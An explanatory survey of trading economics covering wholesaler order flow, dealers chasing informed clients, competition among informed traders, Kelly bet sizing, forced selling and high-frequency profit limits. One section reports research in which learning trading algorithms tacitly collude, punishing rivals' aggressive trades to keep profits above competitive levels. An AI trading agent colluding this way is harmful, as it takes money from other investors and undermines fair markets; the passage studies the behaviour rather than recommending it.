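A study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, compared the spread that traders earn from their customers with what they lose to adverse selection. According to Global Trading's *Who's More Competitive*, wholesalers earned $1.67 in spread from retail investors for every dollar they lost to adverse selection, while traders on exchanges earned 72 cents. Traders who post offers on exchanges would therefore lose money on average without other income, such as the rebates that many exchanges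 pay them.

Individual investors get part of the benefit, since wholesalers usually give them slightly better prices than the exchange does. The SEC thought they should get more. It estimated that wholesalers' prices were 1.08 basis points worse than they would be if firms competed for each order, a difference of $1.5 billion a year (Cosgrove 2022). Its 2022 proposal, the *Order Competition Rule*, would have required wholesalers to expose many of these orders to competition before filling them.

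A forecaster on the open exchange cannot reach these orders and can trade only with the remaining customers. Suppose 200 informed traders and 800 liquidity traders use an exchange for the $0-or-$100 asset, and wholesalers then take the orders of half the liquidity traders. Informed traders' share of the exchange's customers rises from a fifth to a third, so the cost of trading rises from $10 to $16.67. Each informed trader's profit on a first trade falls from $40 to $33.33, and their total profit falls from $8,000 to about $6,700.

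Total profit falls by only a sixth because the remaining liquidity traders pay more, which they may not be willing to do. If the maximum each will pay is spread evenly between $0 and $40, as in an earlier example, the exchange closes once informed traders exceed about 27% of arrivals. The wholesalers would then have closed the exchange and left the forecasters with no profit, even though half of the liquidity traders were still trading elsewhere.

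A forecaster could try to pass as an ordinary individual. The law firm Vedder Price says the SEC's proposal covered orders of less than $200,000 from people who average no more than 40 trades a day. Someone who stayed just within both limits could trade almost $8 million a day. That is far less than $62.5 million, the best purchase under the square-root law for a 0.5% edge in a busy share. A wholesaler that kept losing to the same broker's customers would also have good reason to pay less for that broker's orders or stop taking them.

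### Why a dealer might welcome an informed client

*Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (Pinter, Wang and Zou, 2022) argues that being recognised can help a forecaster as well as hurt them. A dealer who trades with a well-informed client learns which way the price is likely to go, and can use this when quoting prices to other customers. Dealers may therefore compete for the client by offering a better price, which the paper calls information chasing.

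Their model has one informed client, several dealers and a group of liquidity traders. An asset will turn out to be worth $1 more or $1 less than its current price, and the client has a forecast that is right 80% of the time. On average, each unit the client trades is then worth 60 cents more to the client than the current price. The steps are as follows:

- The client asks several dealers for both a buying and a selling price for 50 units, without saying which way it wants to trade.
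- The dealer who wins the trade at the current price expects to lose $30 on it, but now knows the forecast.
- One hundred liquidity traders then ask all the dealers for prices, each for one unit. The dealer who knows the forecast can offer the best price on the side likely to make money and leave the other side to rivals.
- The rivals know that they will tend to win the bad trades, so they quote cautiously. This lets the informed dealer earn an average of 30 cents per liquidity trader, or $30 in total.

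The $30 gain covers the $30 loss, so the client pays no spread. The money still comes from the liquidity traders, through the dealer. Even a perfect forecast would earn the client only $50, because that is all the liquidity traders would lose.

The better price does not extend to large trades either. If the client had the same forecast but wanted 100 units, the dealer would lose $60 and recover only $30 from the liquidity traders, so it would have to charge the client 30 cents a unit.

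Pinter and colleagues tested the idea on UK government bonds, which investors buy from dealers who know them. Their records cover 21 dealers and 576 clients from August 2011 to December 2017. They ranked the hedge funds and asset managers by trading profit relative to volume and classed the top third, 97 clients, as informed. These clients paid about 0.5 basis points less, or about £500 on a £10 million trade, than pension funds, insurers and other less sophisticated clients who traded the same bond with the same dealer on the same day.

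Lower trading costs raise profits, so some clients in this test may have made the top third *because* they got better prices. Pinter and colleagues also chose the informed clients in other ways, including by the price change in the 20 days after each trade. The discount was then about 0.3 to 0.45 basis points, so this effect explains at most part of it.

The dealers seem to have used what they learned, because in months when a dealer gave informed clients better prices, it also did better over the following 20 days on its trades with everyone else. But an informed client paid more in months when its own trades predicted prices unusually well. A dealer knows which firm is asking for a price but not how strong the firm's forecast is that day, and the firm would always like to seem less sure than it is. *Size Discount and Size Penalty*, by the same three researchers, also found that a given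 client pays more for larger trades, especially if it is sophisticated. A client with a good reputation can therefore get a discount, but it still pays extra to trade on an unusually good forecast or to place a large order based on one.

The discounts can be much larger in a crisis. *Dealers, Information, and Liquidity Crises in Safe Assets* (Czech and Monroe, 2025) studied the collapse in UK government bond prices in September 2022. At its worst, informed clients paid about 20 basis points less than others who traded the same bond with the same dealer in the same half-hour. Trading costs had averaged 3 basis points before the crisis. Dealers with more informed clients then charged their uninformed clients about 10 basis points more, and traded anonymously with other dealers to profit from what they had learned.

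Information chasing requires dealers to know who the client is, the trade to stay private, and other customers to arrive while the information is still useful. It should not happen on an exchange, where everyone sees each trade. Pinter and colleagues expect it to disappear from dealer markets too if the same asset trades on an exchange with public prices. Evidence from currency markets is mixed. *Price Discovery* (2010) found narrower spreads for the customers whom dealers considered best informed, while Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found higher markups for clients whose trades predicted prices.

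Bookmakers can learn from winning customers much more cheaply than bond dealers can, by cutting those customers' stakes instead of closing their accounts. A $10 bet from someone with a 5% edge costs the bookmaker 50 cents on average and shows which of its odds are wrong. A bond dealer who wants to learn a hedge fund's forecast has to accept a trade large enough to be worth the fund's time. The fund gets a better price, but it also reveals its forecast to a dealer who can trade on it before the fund has finished buying.

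## Competition among traders with similar forecasts

The single informed trader in Kyle's model buys only enough to move the price halfway to the true value. Several traders with the same forecast together buy more than this, because if one holds back, the others increase their purchases. As a group, they pay higher prices and earn less than one trader would have earned alone.

### Splitting one forecast

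Suppose that *N* traders all know the share's true value, *v*, and that everything else in the one-round model stays the same. A trader who orders *x* shares while the others order *X* in total expects a profit of

(*v* − *p*₀ − *λX* − *λx*) × *x*

Setting the derivative to zero, and noting that all *N* traders will choose the same order, gives

*x* = (*v* − *p*₀) / ((*N* + 1)*λ*)

The market makers' break-even condition now implies *λ* = *σ*ᵥ√*N* / ((*N* + 1)*σ*ᵤ). The traders' combined expected profit is therefore

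*σ*ᵥ*σ*ᵤ × √*N* / (*N* + 1)

In the earlier example, *σ*ᵥ*σ*ᵤ was $500,000.

| Informed traders | Combined profit ÷ *σ*ᵥ*σ*ᵤ | Combined profit | Profit each | How far the price moves towards the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | $250,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.47 | $236,000 | $118,000 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.40 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.30 | $150,000 | $16,700 | 90% |
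| 100 | 0.10 | $49,500 | $495 | 99% |

If a share opens at $50 and is worth $55, a single trader buys 100,000 shares at an average of $52.50. If four traders each buy 50,000 shares, they push the price to $54 and gain only $1 a share. A second trader barely reduces the combined profit but cuts the first trader's profit by more than half.

Competition reduces the traders' profits because their forecasts overlap. Suppose instead that the share's value is the sum of *N* independent parts and that each trader knows only one of them. One trader might have predicted next quarter's sales, and another the result of a lawsuit. A trader with good news about sales has no reason to expect the others to be buying too, so each trades on their own part of the value as Kyle's single trader would. Their combined profit is $250,000 regardless of the number of traders. A hundred such traders would earn $2,500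 each, about five times as much as a hundred traders with the same forecast.

### Racing to trade first

A single informed trader can double the profit from one round of trading by spreading orders over the day. When several traders have the same information, each must trade early, before the others buy the underpriced shares. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) showed in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* that such traders reveal most of what they know very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the price reaches the true value at once and depth becomes infinite. The informed traders then earn no profit because liquidity traders no longer lose money to them.

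The model's solution for the running example shows how much two rivals lose by racing to trade. The total variance of the liquidity traders' orders is the same in every row of the table.

| Rounds of trading in the day | One trader's profit | Two rivals' combined profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $250,000 | $236,000 |
| 4 | $365,000 | $312,000 |
| 10 | $422,000 | $274,000 |
| 100 | over $480,000 | $92,000 |
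| 23,400 (one a second) | almost $500,000 | $6,000 |

A few extra rounds help the rivals by letting them buy some shares before the price has moved far. With many rounds, each one removes about 47% of the remaining variance. At one round a second, the price would reflect 96% of the information after five seconds, leaving the rivals almost nothing to exploit for the rest of the day.

This result requires the rivals to have exactly the same information. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) describes a model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader has a different noisy estimate of the value. These traders still have some private information after the price reflects what they share. Disagreement also slows trading. In later work with two co-authors, Kyle found that traders adjust their positions gradually when each trusts their own information more than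 other people's.

### Crowding in real orders

Investors who place large orders in the same stock on the same day share the resulting price impact. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) studied 7.7 million metaorders that institutions placed in US stocks between January 2007 and June 2010. The database contained an average of about five metaorders per stock per day.

They compared two ways the orders' effects might combine. Either each metaorder has its own square-root impact and these impacts add up, or the market responds only to the net total of buying and selling. The second fitted better. For the share in the earlier square-root examples, four purchases of $10 million would together raise the price by about 0.4%, rather than the 0.8% from adding four separate impacts, but each buyer would face the whole 0.4% instead of the 0.2% from buying alone.

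This can make a profitable trade lose money. A trader with an edge of 0.25% in this share earns the most, about $13,000, by buying $15.6 million. If two traders have the same forecast and each buys that amount, they earn about $2,200 each. If four do so, the average impact rises to 0.33%, and each loses about $13,000. They could avoid the loss by stopping when the price reached the forecast, but a trader may not notice the other buyers in time, since the best-fitting formula explained less than 0.4% of the variation in daily price changes.

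Trading in small amounts does not solve the problem either. The average price change was positive even for the smallest metaorders and did not approach zero as they got smaller, because other investors tended to trade in the same direction. Part of this may be due to a flaw in the data, which do not link metaorders from the same investor. Bucci and colleagues also measured price changes from market open to close, so their figures include the effect of any news that prompted several investors to buy.

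### What happens after a pattern is published

Academic research offers another way to measure crowding, because a published paper gives every trader the same forecast. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that earlier papers had found to predict which shares would do better than others. Returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower after the period each paper had studied, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% on newer data before publication and 4.2% afterwards.

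The first drop mostly reflects luck, since researchers who try many variables will find some that worked by chance. Readers of the published paper cannot have caused much of it. McLean and Pontiff attributed the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. The exact split is uncertain. Their earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), used 82 variables and put the two drops at about 10% and 35%.

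Later evidence suggests that publication was only part of the cause. The article *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* reports that several kinds of strategy weakened markedly after the early 2000s, when cheap computing made quantitative research and trading much more common. These included strategies based on patterns that traders could find through brute-force searches of the data, without a published paper. Traders with similar computers and data can evidently find the same patterns independently.

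Some profit remained because competition is weaker where trading is expensive. In McLean and Pontiff's study, the remaining returns were higher in shares that were hard to trade and had large price swings independent of the wider market. According to CUHK Business School, a large study of machine-learned trading strategies also found that their unusual returns were concentrated in shares that are difficult to arbitrage, meaning that correcting their prices is costly or risky. Much of the remaining profit is therefore in shares that a large trader cannot buy cheaply.

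### AI traders that learn only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), presented to the National Bureau of Economic Research in July, examines what limits AI traders' profits when they compete with people. In the model, each person receives a private, noisy signal of the asset's value, while the AI traders receive none. Each AI trader follows a rule for how much to buy or sell at each price and improves it by trial and error, using only its profits as feedback.

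However they start, all the AI traders end up with the rule that a perfectly rational trader without a signal would use. As more AI traders adopt it, each one's profit falls towards zero. The most sophisticated people, who use both their signals and the price, always earn more than the AI traders.

Even the least sophisticated people, who ignore the information in prices, often do better than the AI traders. The AI traders do better only when there is little noise trading and the private signals are of middling quality. If the signals are very good, people already have better information than the price contains, and if they are very poor, the price contains too little information for the AI to learn from.

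The sophisticated people's advantage depends entirely on their private signals. In the model, a trader's expected profit after trading costs is proportional to the average squared gap between the price and that trader's estimate of the value. The AI knows only the price, while the sophisticated person knows both the price and a private signal. Extra information can only increase this average gap, so the person earns more. The same proof would show that a person with a signal earns more than an equally rational person without one.

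The ranking can reverse if the AI also has a signal. Suppose the asset's value has a variance of 4 given the price, a person's signal explains 25% of it, and an AI's analysis of company filings explains 36%. The signals then add 1.00 to the person's average squared gap and 1.44 to the AI's, so the AI earns more. The researchers deliberately excluded this case to isolate what an algorithm can achieve by learning from prices. Their theorem therefore does not apply to an AI that forecasts better by reading the same public documents as everyone else.

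The result about crowding is more robust. If all the AI traders have the same excellent forecast and trade only with liquidity traders who want to sell a fixed number of shares, doubling the number of AI traders halves the number of shares each one buys. In this model, the gap between the price and the forecast also halves, because each trader needs less compensation for holding a smaller position. Each trader's profit therefore falls to a quarter of its previous level, and their combined profit falls by half. A private signal protects AI traders from better-informed people, but competition from copies of themselves still reduces their profits.

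### Algorithms that disrupt one another's training

AI traders can also make it harder for one another to learn. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained neural networks to trade in simulated markets for ten US shares. The networks learned from public information and had to discover how their own orders affected prices. While learning, they experimented by investing random fractions of their money. These trades moved prices for reasons unrelated to the shares' prospects, and the other networks had to learn from the distorted prices.

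The simulations compared the networks with ideal traders who understood the market perfectly.

| AI traders | Their combined wealth, relative to the share's market value | Ideal traders' return per period | AI traders' return per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | about 0.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | about −1.9% |

The ideal traders' returns also fell as competition and price impact increased, but the five large AI traders lost money.

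To isolate the effect of experimentation, Gufler and colleagues trained some networks alongside ideal traders and others alongside networks that were still experimenting. They then tested both groups against the same fully trained opponents. With five large traders, the networks trained alongside ideal traders ended each period with 2.8% more money than the others. With two small traders, the difference was only 0.2% and varied too widely between shares to mean much.

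A separate calculation for the five large traders, however, attributed only about 1.0 percentage point of their shortfall to training among other networks that were experimenting, and 2.9 points to failing to find the best response even when opponents' behaviour stayed fixed. The opponents' mistakes offset 0.9 points, because an ideal trader could have profited from them.

Real investment firms could avoid much of this interference by training on past data or in private simulations instead of placing random orders in the market. But past prices do not show how rivals would react to a new trader. An AI that earns 3.7% when tested alone could still do badly if several large competitors start using similar software.

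### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Rivals could avoid most of these losses if they all traded less. In the one-round example, traders who acted as one would share $250,000, whereas competing traders would share $236,000 if there were two of them and $49,500 if there were a hundred. Collusion can restore the single trader's profit but cannot raise it further, because the liquidity traders lose no more than that.

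Each member of a colluding group has an incentive to cheat. Suppose the share is worth $55 and two colluding traders each order 50,000 shares, earning $125,000 apiece. If one secretly orders 75,000 instead, that trader earns about $140,600 and the other earns only $93,750. Human traders might agree to punish cheating, but that would normally require illegal communication.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning algorithms could keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. The researchers simulated a repeated version of Kyle's model in which two algorithms were given the value of a new asset in each round. The market also included investors who ignored news and bought whenever the price fell below its long-run average, and market makers who tried to avoid unwanted inventory as well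 as set accurate prices.

The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table scoring how well each action has worked in each situation. An algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time. The algorithms' inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. They learned to trade less in two ways.

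In the first, both algorithms traded cautiously if the previous price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. If it had moved a lot, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively in the next round and earned less. When Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade more for a single round, this punishment followed and mostly ended within two rounds. When they hid the previous price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared.

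This mechanism works only if prices clearly reveal what the traders did, which requires little random trading and many investors who ignore news. It works better when the algorithms give more weight to future profits. With two algorithms, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, while perfect cooperation would have raised them by about 12.5% in that market.

The second mechanism came from a mistake in learning. In a market with a lot of random trading, an aggressive order sometimes produced a large loss through bad luck. The algorithm then gave that action too low a score and stopped using it, so the score was never corrected. When luck made a score too high, the algorithm kept using the action and eventually corrected the score. Both algorithms therefore stopped trading aggressively too soon, which happened to raise their combined profits. Neither punished the other for trading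 more. This mechanism appeared when there was a lot of random trading or when few investors ignored the news. It became stronger as random trading increased, while the first mechanism became weaker.

Lillo and Macrì (2024) found similar behaviour in a different task. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, two deep-learning algorithms that each had a large order to carry out departed from the competitive outcome.

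It is unclear whether this could happen in a real market. The simulations by Dou and colleagues took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during normal trading hours, that would take about 3 to 8,500 years. Firms can train algorithms much faster in simulations, but the simulated rivals would have to resemble the real ones. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, also asked whether traders would have enough data, since market conditions vary widely from one episode to the next.

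Another objection concerns the word "collusion". Brown (2025) argued in the *Bloomberg Law* article "Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work" that people cannot collude without an agreement or any intent to do wrong. That matters for the law, but the label does not affect the traders' profits.

Better algorithms and new traders are a greater threat to these profits. Collusion generally weakened as Dou and colleagues increased the number of algorithms from two to nine, so the large groups that would gain most from cooperating are also the least able to do it. The second mechanism is especially fragile, because a firm that noticed its rivals were too cautious could trade more without provoking a response. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues acknowledged that a superior algorithm could disrupt this kind of collusion. They argued that traders would avoid adopting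 one because they feared starting a race that left everyone worse off, and in their simulations the algorithms did settle on less advanced settings. A new firm with no share of the existing profits would have much less reason to avoid a superior algorithm.

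## Bet size, borrowed money and forced selling

A trader can forecast well and still go broke. Favourable bets sometimes lose, and a trader who stakes too much on each one may have little money left by the time the bets win. If the trader has borrowed money, the lender can also force a sale before the forecast comes true.

### How much to bet

Someone who gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up with 99% of the original money, although the average return was zero. Larger swings do more damage. A useful approximation is

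compound growth ≈ mean return − variance/2

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the variance is 1%, so the money shrinks by about 0.5% per period.

Doubling every bet doubles the mean return but quadruples the variance, so there is a best size. Suppose each dollar invested earns *μ* on average, with standard deviation *σ*. If a trader invests *f* times their capital, the capital grows at a rate of about *fμ* − *f*²*σ*²/2, which is highest when *f* = *μ*/*σ*². This is the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published the idea behind it in 1956. At twice the Kelly size, growth falls to about zero, and beyond that the trader's capital tends to shrink.

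For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the exact Kelly stake is 60% minus 40%, or 20% of capital. The table shows what happens to $1,000 after 100 such bets.

| Share of capital staked each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $7,245 | $4,501 |
| 20% | $50,500 | $7,490 |
| 40% | $2.2 million | $783 |
| 60% | $83.5 million | $0.21 |

Every bet in the table is favourable, and larger stakes always raise the average result. But at a 60% stake, a few extremely lucky runs produce that average, and the typical bettor loses almost everything.

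Overconfidence has the same effect. If the true chance of winning is 55%, the Kelly stake is 10%, and someone who believes the chance is 60% and so stakes 20% will have almost no growth.

The Kelly rule also shows when a trader's own capital matters more than the market's depth. Take the earlier share with $1 billion of daily volume, 2% volatility and an edge of 0.5%, and suppose that the trader holds it for a day and can sell without cost. Combining the Kelly rule with square-root price impact gives these purchases:

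| Trader's capital | Best purchase | Purchase ÷ capital | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $8.0 million | 8.0 | $30,500 |
| $10 million | $33.5 million | 3.3 | $85,700 |
| $100 million | $56.9 million | 0.6 | $103,500 |

With unlimited capital, the trader would buy $62.5 million and earn about $104,000. The poorest trader needs to borrow heavily, but the richest doesn't need to borrow.

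### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb suggested that an investor who received the news a day early would go bust within a year. In November 2023, the investment firm Elm Wealth tested a version of this claim in a game with about 120 young adults trained in finance. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the game.

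Each player received $50 and saw Wall Street Journal front pages from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with market prices blacked out. For each page, the player could bet on or against US shares and 30-year government bonds at prices from before the news. Players could bet up to 50 times their money on each.

The participants finished with $51.62 on average, which is not statistically different from breaking even, and 16% went bust. They predicted the direction of the market correctly only 51.5% of the time, and did not bet more when they were more likely to be right. On about 30% of trading days they bet more than 20 times their money, so a 5% move against them would have wiped them out.

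Elm Wealth calculated that fixed bets of six times capital on shares and eight times on bonds would have prevented every bankruptcy. The average gain would have been only 10%, because the players' forecasts were barely better than chance. Five senior professional traders predicted the direction correctly 63% of the time and skipped about a third of the opportunities. None lost money, and on average they finished with 2.3 times their starting wealth.

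The bankruptcy rate probably exaggerates how carelessly people would treat their savings. The players were risking $50 that someone had just given them.

### AI models in the same game

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a repeat of the game in June 2026 with four AI models. Each model played ten times, starting with an imaginary $1 million, and was told to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all their financial wealth at stake. Elm then ran stronger versions of three of the models. Finally, it told the models to read *The Missing Billionaires*, a book on bet sizing by Elm's Victor Haghani and James White, before they played.

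| Model | Correct direction | Average share bet ÷ wealth | Average final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.8 | $2.59 million |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 6.9 | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 11.9 | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 11.7 | $0.49 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 5.2 | $3.34 million |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | 6.1 | $2.76 million |
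| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 14.6 | $0.53 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the book | 65.3% | 1.7 | $1.37 million |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, with the book | 61.5% | 1.1 | $1.20 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the book | 57.9% | 3.3 | $1.30 million |
| Grok, standard version, with the book | 46.8% | 2.2 | $1.12 million |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost half its money despite being right more often than wrong. Its mean return was 8.3% a day, with a standard deviation of 53.3%, so the approximation gives compound growth of 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day. If its bets had been 70% smaller, the same predictions would have grown its money by about 1.2% a day.

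When Elm Wealth gave the four models a game with a biased coin, they all explained the Kelly rule well and based their bets on it, but they did not apply it to shares and bonds. Reading the book made their bets much smaller and left their accuracy about the same, and all four then made money. But Claude and GPT-5 made less than before, and Elm thinks they may have become too cautious.

The results are better evidence about bet sizing than about forecasting. Each model had the same 30 opportunities every time and tended to bet on them in much the same way, so luck alone could easily move its hit rate by nine percentage points. Some guesses may also have drawn on memorized training data about these days. Elm checked the written reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of this, but memorized data could affect a guess without appearing in the reasoning. The makers have since released stronger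 models.

Unlike live trading contests between AI models, the game had no trading costs, interest or price impact. Price impact would matter little for a player with $1 million in two of the world's busiest markets, but it would matter for a large fund. Players could also hold every position until the next day's close, whereas a real lender might have closed some positions during the day.

### Large losses with perfect foresight

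Even a trader who knows exactly how shares will perform over the next five years can suffer huge losses before those five years are up. *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor*, a study by the investment firm Alpha Architect, measured these losses using historical prices for the 500 largest US companies. Its imaginary investor buys the 10% of these companies that will have the highest returns over the next five years, and repeats this every five years from 1927 to 2016.

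The portfolio grew by about 29% a year before costs, but it lost 76% of its value between August 1929 and May 1932. An investor who had borrowed 32 cents for every dollar of their own at the 1929 peak would have lost everything.

Much of that loss came from the collapse of the whole stock market. Also betting against the worst future performers should remove most of the market's effect, and it raised the return to 46% a year. The combined portfolio still lost 47% at one point, and in some 12-month periods it trailed the S&P 500 index by 50 percentage points or more. Clients without this foresight might well have withdrawn their money.

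Calmer periods are less dangerous, but the perfect portfolio can still lose money in them. BloombergQuint's *The Perfect Bull Market Portfolio Might Have Blown Up Your Firm* describes a later test on a decade of rising prices. The portfolio fell by more than 22% at one point, six percentage points more than the index's largest fall.

### Why funds sell when the expected profit is largest

In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys something in one market and sells it for more in another, without risking any money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argued that almost all real arbitrage requires capital and involves risk, and that a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money. Clients cannot judge a specialist's forecasts directly, so they judge the results. If a mispricing grows before it disappears, the specialist loses money and clients may withdraw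 theirs.

Suppose a fund manager correctly predicts that a share priced at $40 will eventually reach $50. The fund has $10 million from clients, borrows another $10 million and buys 500,000 shares. The bank requires the loan to stay at or below half the value of the shares. If the price rose straight to $50, the fund would make $5 million.

Instead, the price first falls to $32. The shares are now worth $16 million and the fund's own money has shrunk to $6 million, enough to support only $12 million of shares. The fund must sell 125,000 shares at a loss. If the clients also withdraw half of the remaining $6 million, it must sell another 187,500.

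| What happens at $32 | Shares the fund keeps | Final result at $50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody forces a sale | 500,000 | $5.0 million profit |
| The bank enforces its limit | 375,000 | $2.75 million profit |
| Clients withdraw money as well | 187,500 | $0.625 million loss |

The forecast was right, but the clients lost money. The fall in price also raised the expected gain on each share from $10 to $18, which made buying more attractive, but the fund had to sell.

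These figures hold only if the fund can sell at $32 without lowering the price. If its sales push the price down, its remaining shares lose value too, and the bank may require it to sell more. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expected arbitrage to work badly when prices were furthest from their true values. A careful manager might prepare by investing less at the start, but this leaves more of the original mispricing in place.

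### The July 2026 sale to Citadel

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI companies, went through a similar cycle in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched it in 2024. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. AI shares then fell sharply, and on 30 July sources said the fund had sold most of its publicly traded shares to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel.

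Reuters could not establish at the time whether the fund's lenders had made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. In August, Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the fund had begun selling shares as it faced "a barrage of margin calls".

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, summarised the Wall Street Journal's account of what happened. Rival traders worked out which shares the fund owned and bet against them, expecting the fund to have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and those sales lowered prices further. Citadel then bought most of the rest at more than 10% below the market price. The discount alone cost the fund roughly $1.6 billion on about $16 billion of shares.

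Aschenbrenner wrote to investors on 24 July that the falling prices had created attractive opportunities to buy, according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026), but his fund was selling less than a week later.

Reports differ on how much the fund had borrowed. The Journal put its leverage at three to four times. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* describes a letter that investors received in November, which gave lower figures. According to the letter, at the start of July the fund owned shares worth 1.6 times its capital and had bet against others equal in value to its capital.

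Timing may explain part of the difference, because losses raise leverage automatically. A fund with the positions in the letter would lose 58% of its capital if the shares it owned fell 30% and the shares it had bet against rose 10%. The shares it owned would then be worth 2.7 times its remaining capital, even though it had bought nothing.

The fund lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. In the November letter, Aschenbrenner wrote that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", so he attributed most of the loss to falling prices rather than to how the fund handled its positions.

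Some of the shares soon recovered. The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026) reports that CoreWeave rose 47%, SanDisk 33% and SK Hynix 19% over five trading days. Citadel's main fund had been roughly flat for July before the purchase and finished the month up 5.9%. A rebound would be expected after forced selling ends, but large technology companies also confirmed plans to spend heavily on AI around then. Neither the rebound nor Situational Awareness's earlier gains prove that its long-term forecast was right. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* mentions another selloff in October.

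### What better forecasting can fix

A trader who can predict a price's path as well as its final level can avoid many forced sales. If the manager in the $40 example had also foreseen the fall, the fund could have waited and bought $20 million of shares at $32, making $11.25 million instead of losing $625,000.

Traders also need to know how accurate their forecasts are. It takes about 400 past bets to distinguish a 55% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, and a trader who mistakes 55% for 60% can set a Kelly stake so large that their capital stops growing. An AI system that makes many similar forecasts could collect this evidence faster than a person who makes a few large bets a year, provided its accuracy doesn't change in the meantime.

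Better forecasting does not change the terms of a loan. The bank in the example could let the fund keep its shares if it believed they were worth $50, but a borrower with a bad forecast would also claim that its shares were underpriced. The bank might also require the fund to put up more of its own money even if the price had not fallen. If it had asked the fund to cover two-thirds of the original $20 million instead of half, the fund would have had to sell $5 million of shares immediately. A trader who foresaw this could borrow less, but would then earn less if the bank never tightened its terms.

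A trader who buys shares with their own money does not face these forced sales. The manager could have bought $10 million of shares at $40 without a loan, held them through any fall and made $2.5 million, half of what the fund had originally hoped for. If clients supplied the money, they would have to agree not to withdraw it early. After Situational Awareness's July losses, its sale to Citadel removed all its leverage and closed its bets against other shares, according to the investor letter described in Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*.

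## The largest possible and largest recorded trading profits

A trader who could see ten seconds into the future of every US share price would have made at most about $21 billion in 2008. Individual trading firms now report more than that in annual revenue, but they trade many other assets, hold positions for longer and earn some of the money without forecasting.

### Seeing ten seconds ahead

The $21 billion figure comes from *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, by the computer scientists Michael Kearns, Alex Kulesza and Yuriy Nevmyvaka. To find out how much very fast traders could be taking from everyone else, they rebuilt the order books of 19 of Nasdaq's busiest shares from a record of every message to and from the exchange in 2008. They then simulated a trader who knew what would happen next.

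This trader could trade up to 100 times a second, buying or selling any number of shares at the prices in the order book. It had to reverse each trade after a fixed time, again at the prices in the book. It always chose the most profitable quantity, which was often zero. If a share's bid is $49.99 and its ask is $50.01, and both are about to rise by one cent, a buyer would pay $50.01 and sell at $50.00, losing a cent a share despite a perfect forecast. If both are about to rise by five cents, the buyer makes three cents a share.

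Prices seldom move far enough in a short time to cover the spread. With ten-second holding periods, the trader made $3.4 billion in the 19 stocks over the year. It made about $120 million with one-second periods and only $62,000 with ten-millisecond periods.

The profit also depended heavily on market depth. Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Yahoo accounted for 73% of the profit. The trader's percentage return was similar in all 19 stocks, but these five had far more shares on offer at profitable prices.

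To scale up the results, Kearns and colleagues used less detailed data from all US exchanges and estimated that a trader with access to every exchange would make about 2.1 times as much as on Nasdaq alone. Across the 19 shares, the number of times a share's best quote changed during the year also predicted the profit closely, so they used it to estimate profits for 6,279 shares. The total was $21.3 billion with ten-second periods, or about 0.04% of the $52 trillion that changed hands that year, and $21 million with ten-millisecond periods. The smaller figure is much less certain because the scaling multiplied the ten-millisecond profit by about 340, compared with about six for the ten-second profit.

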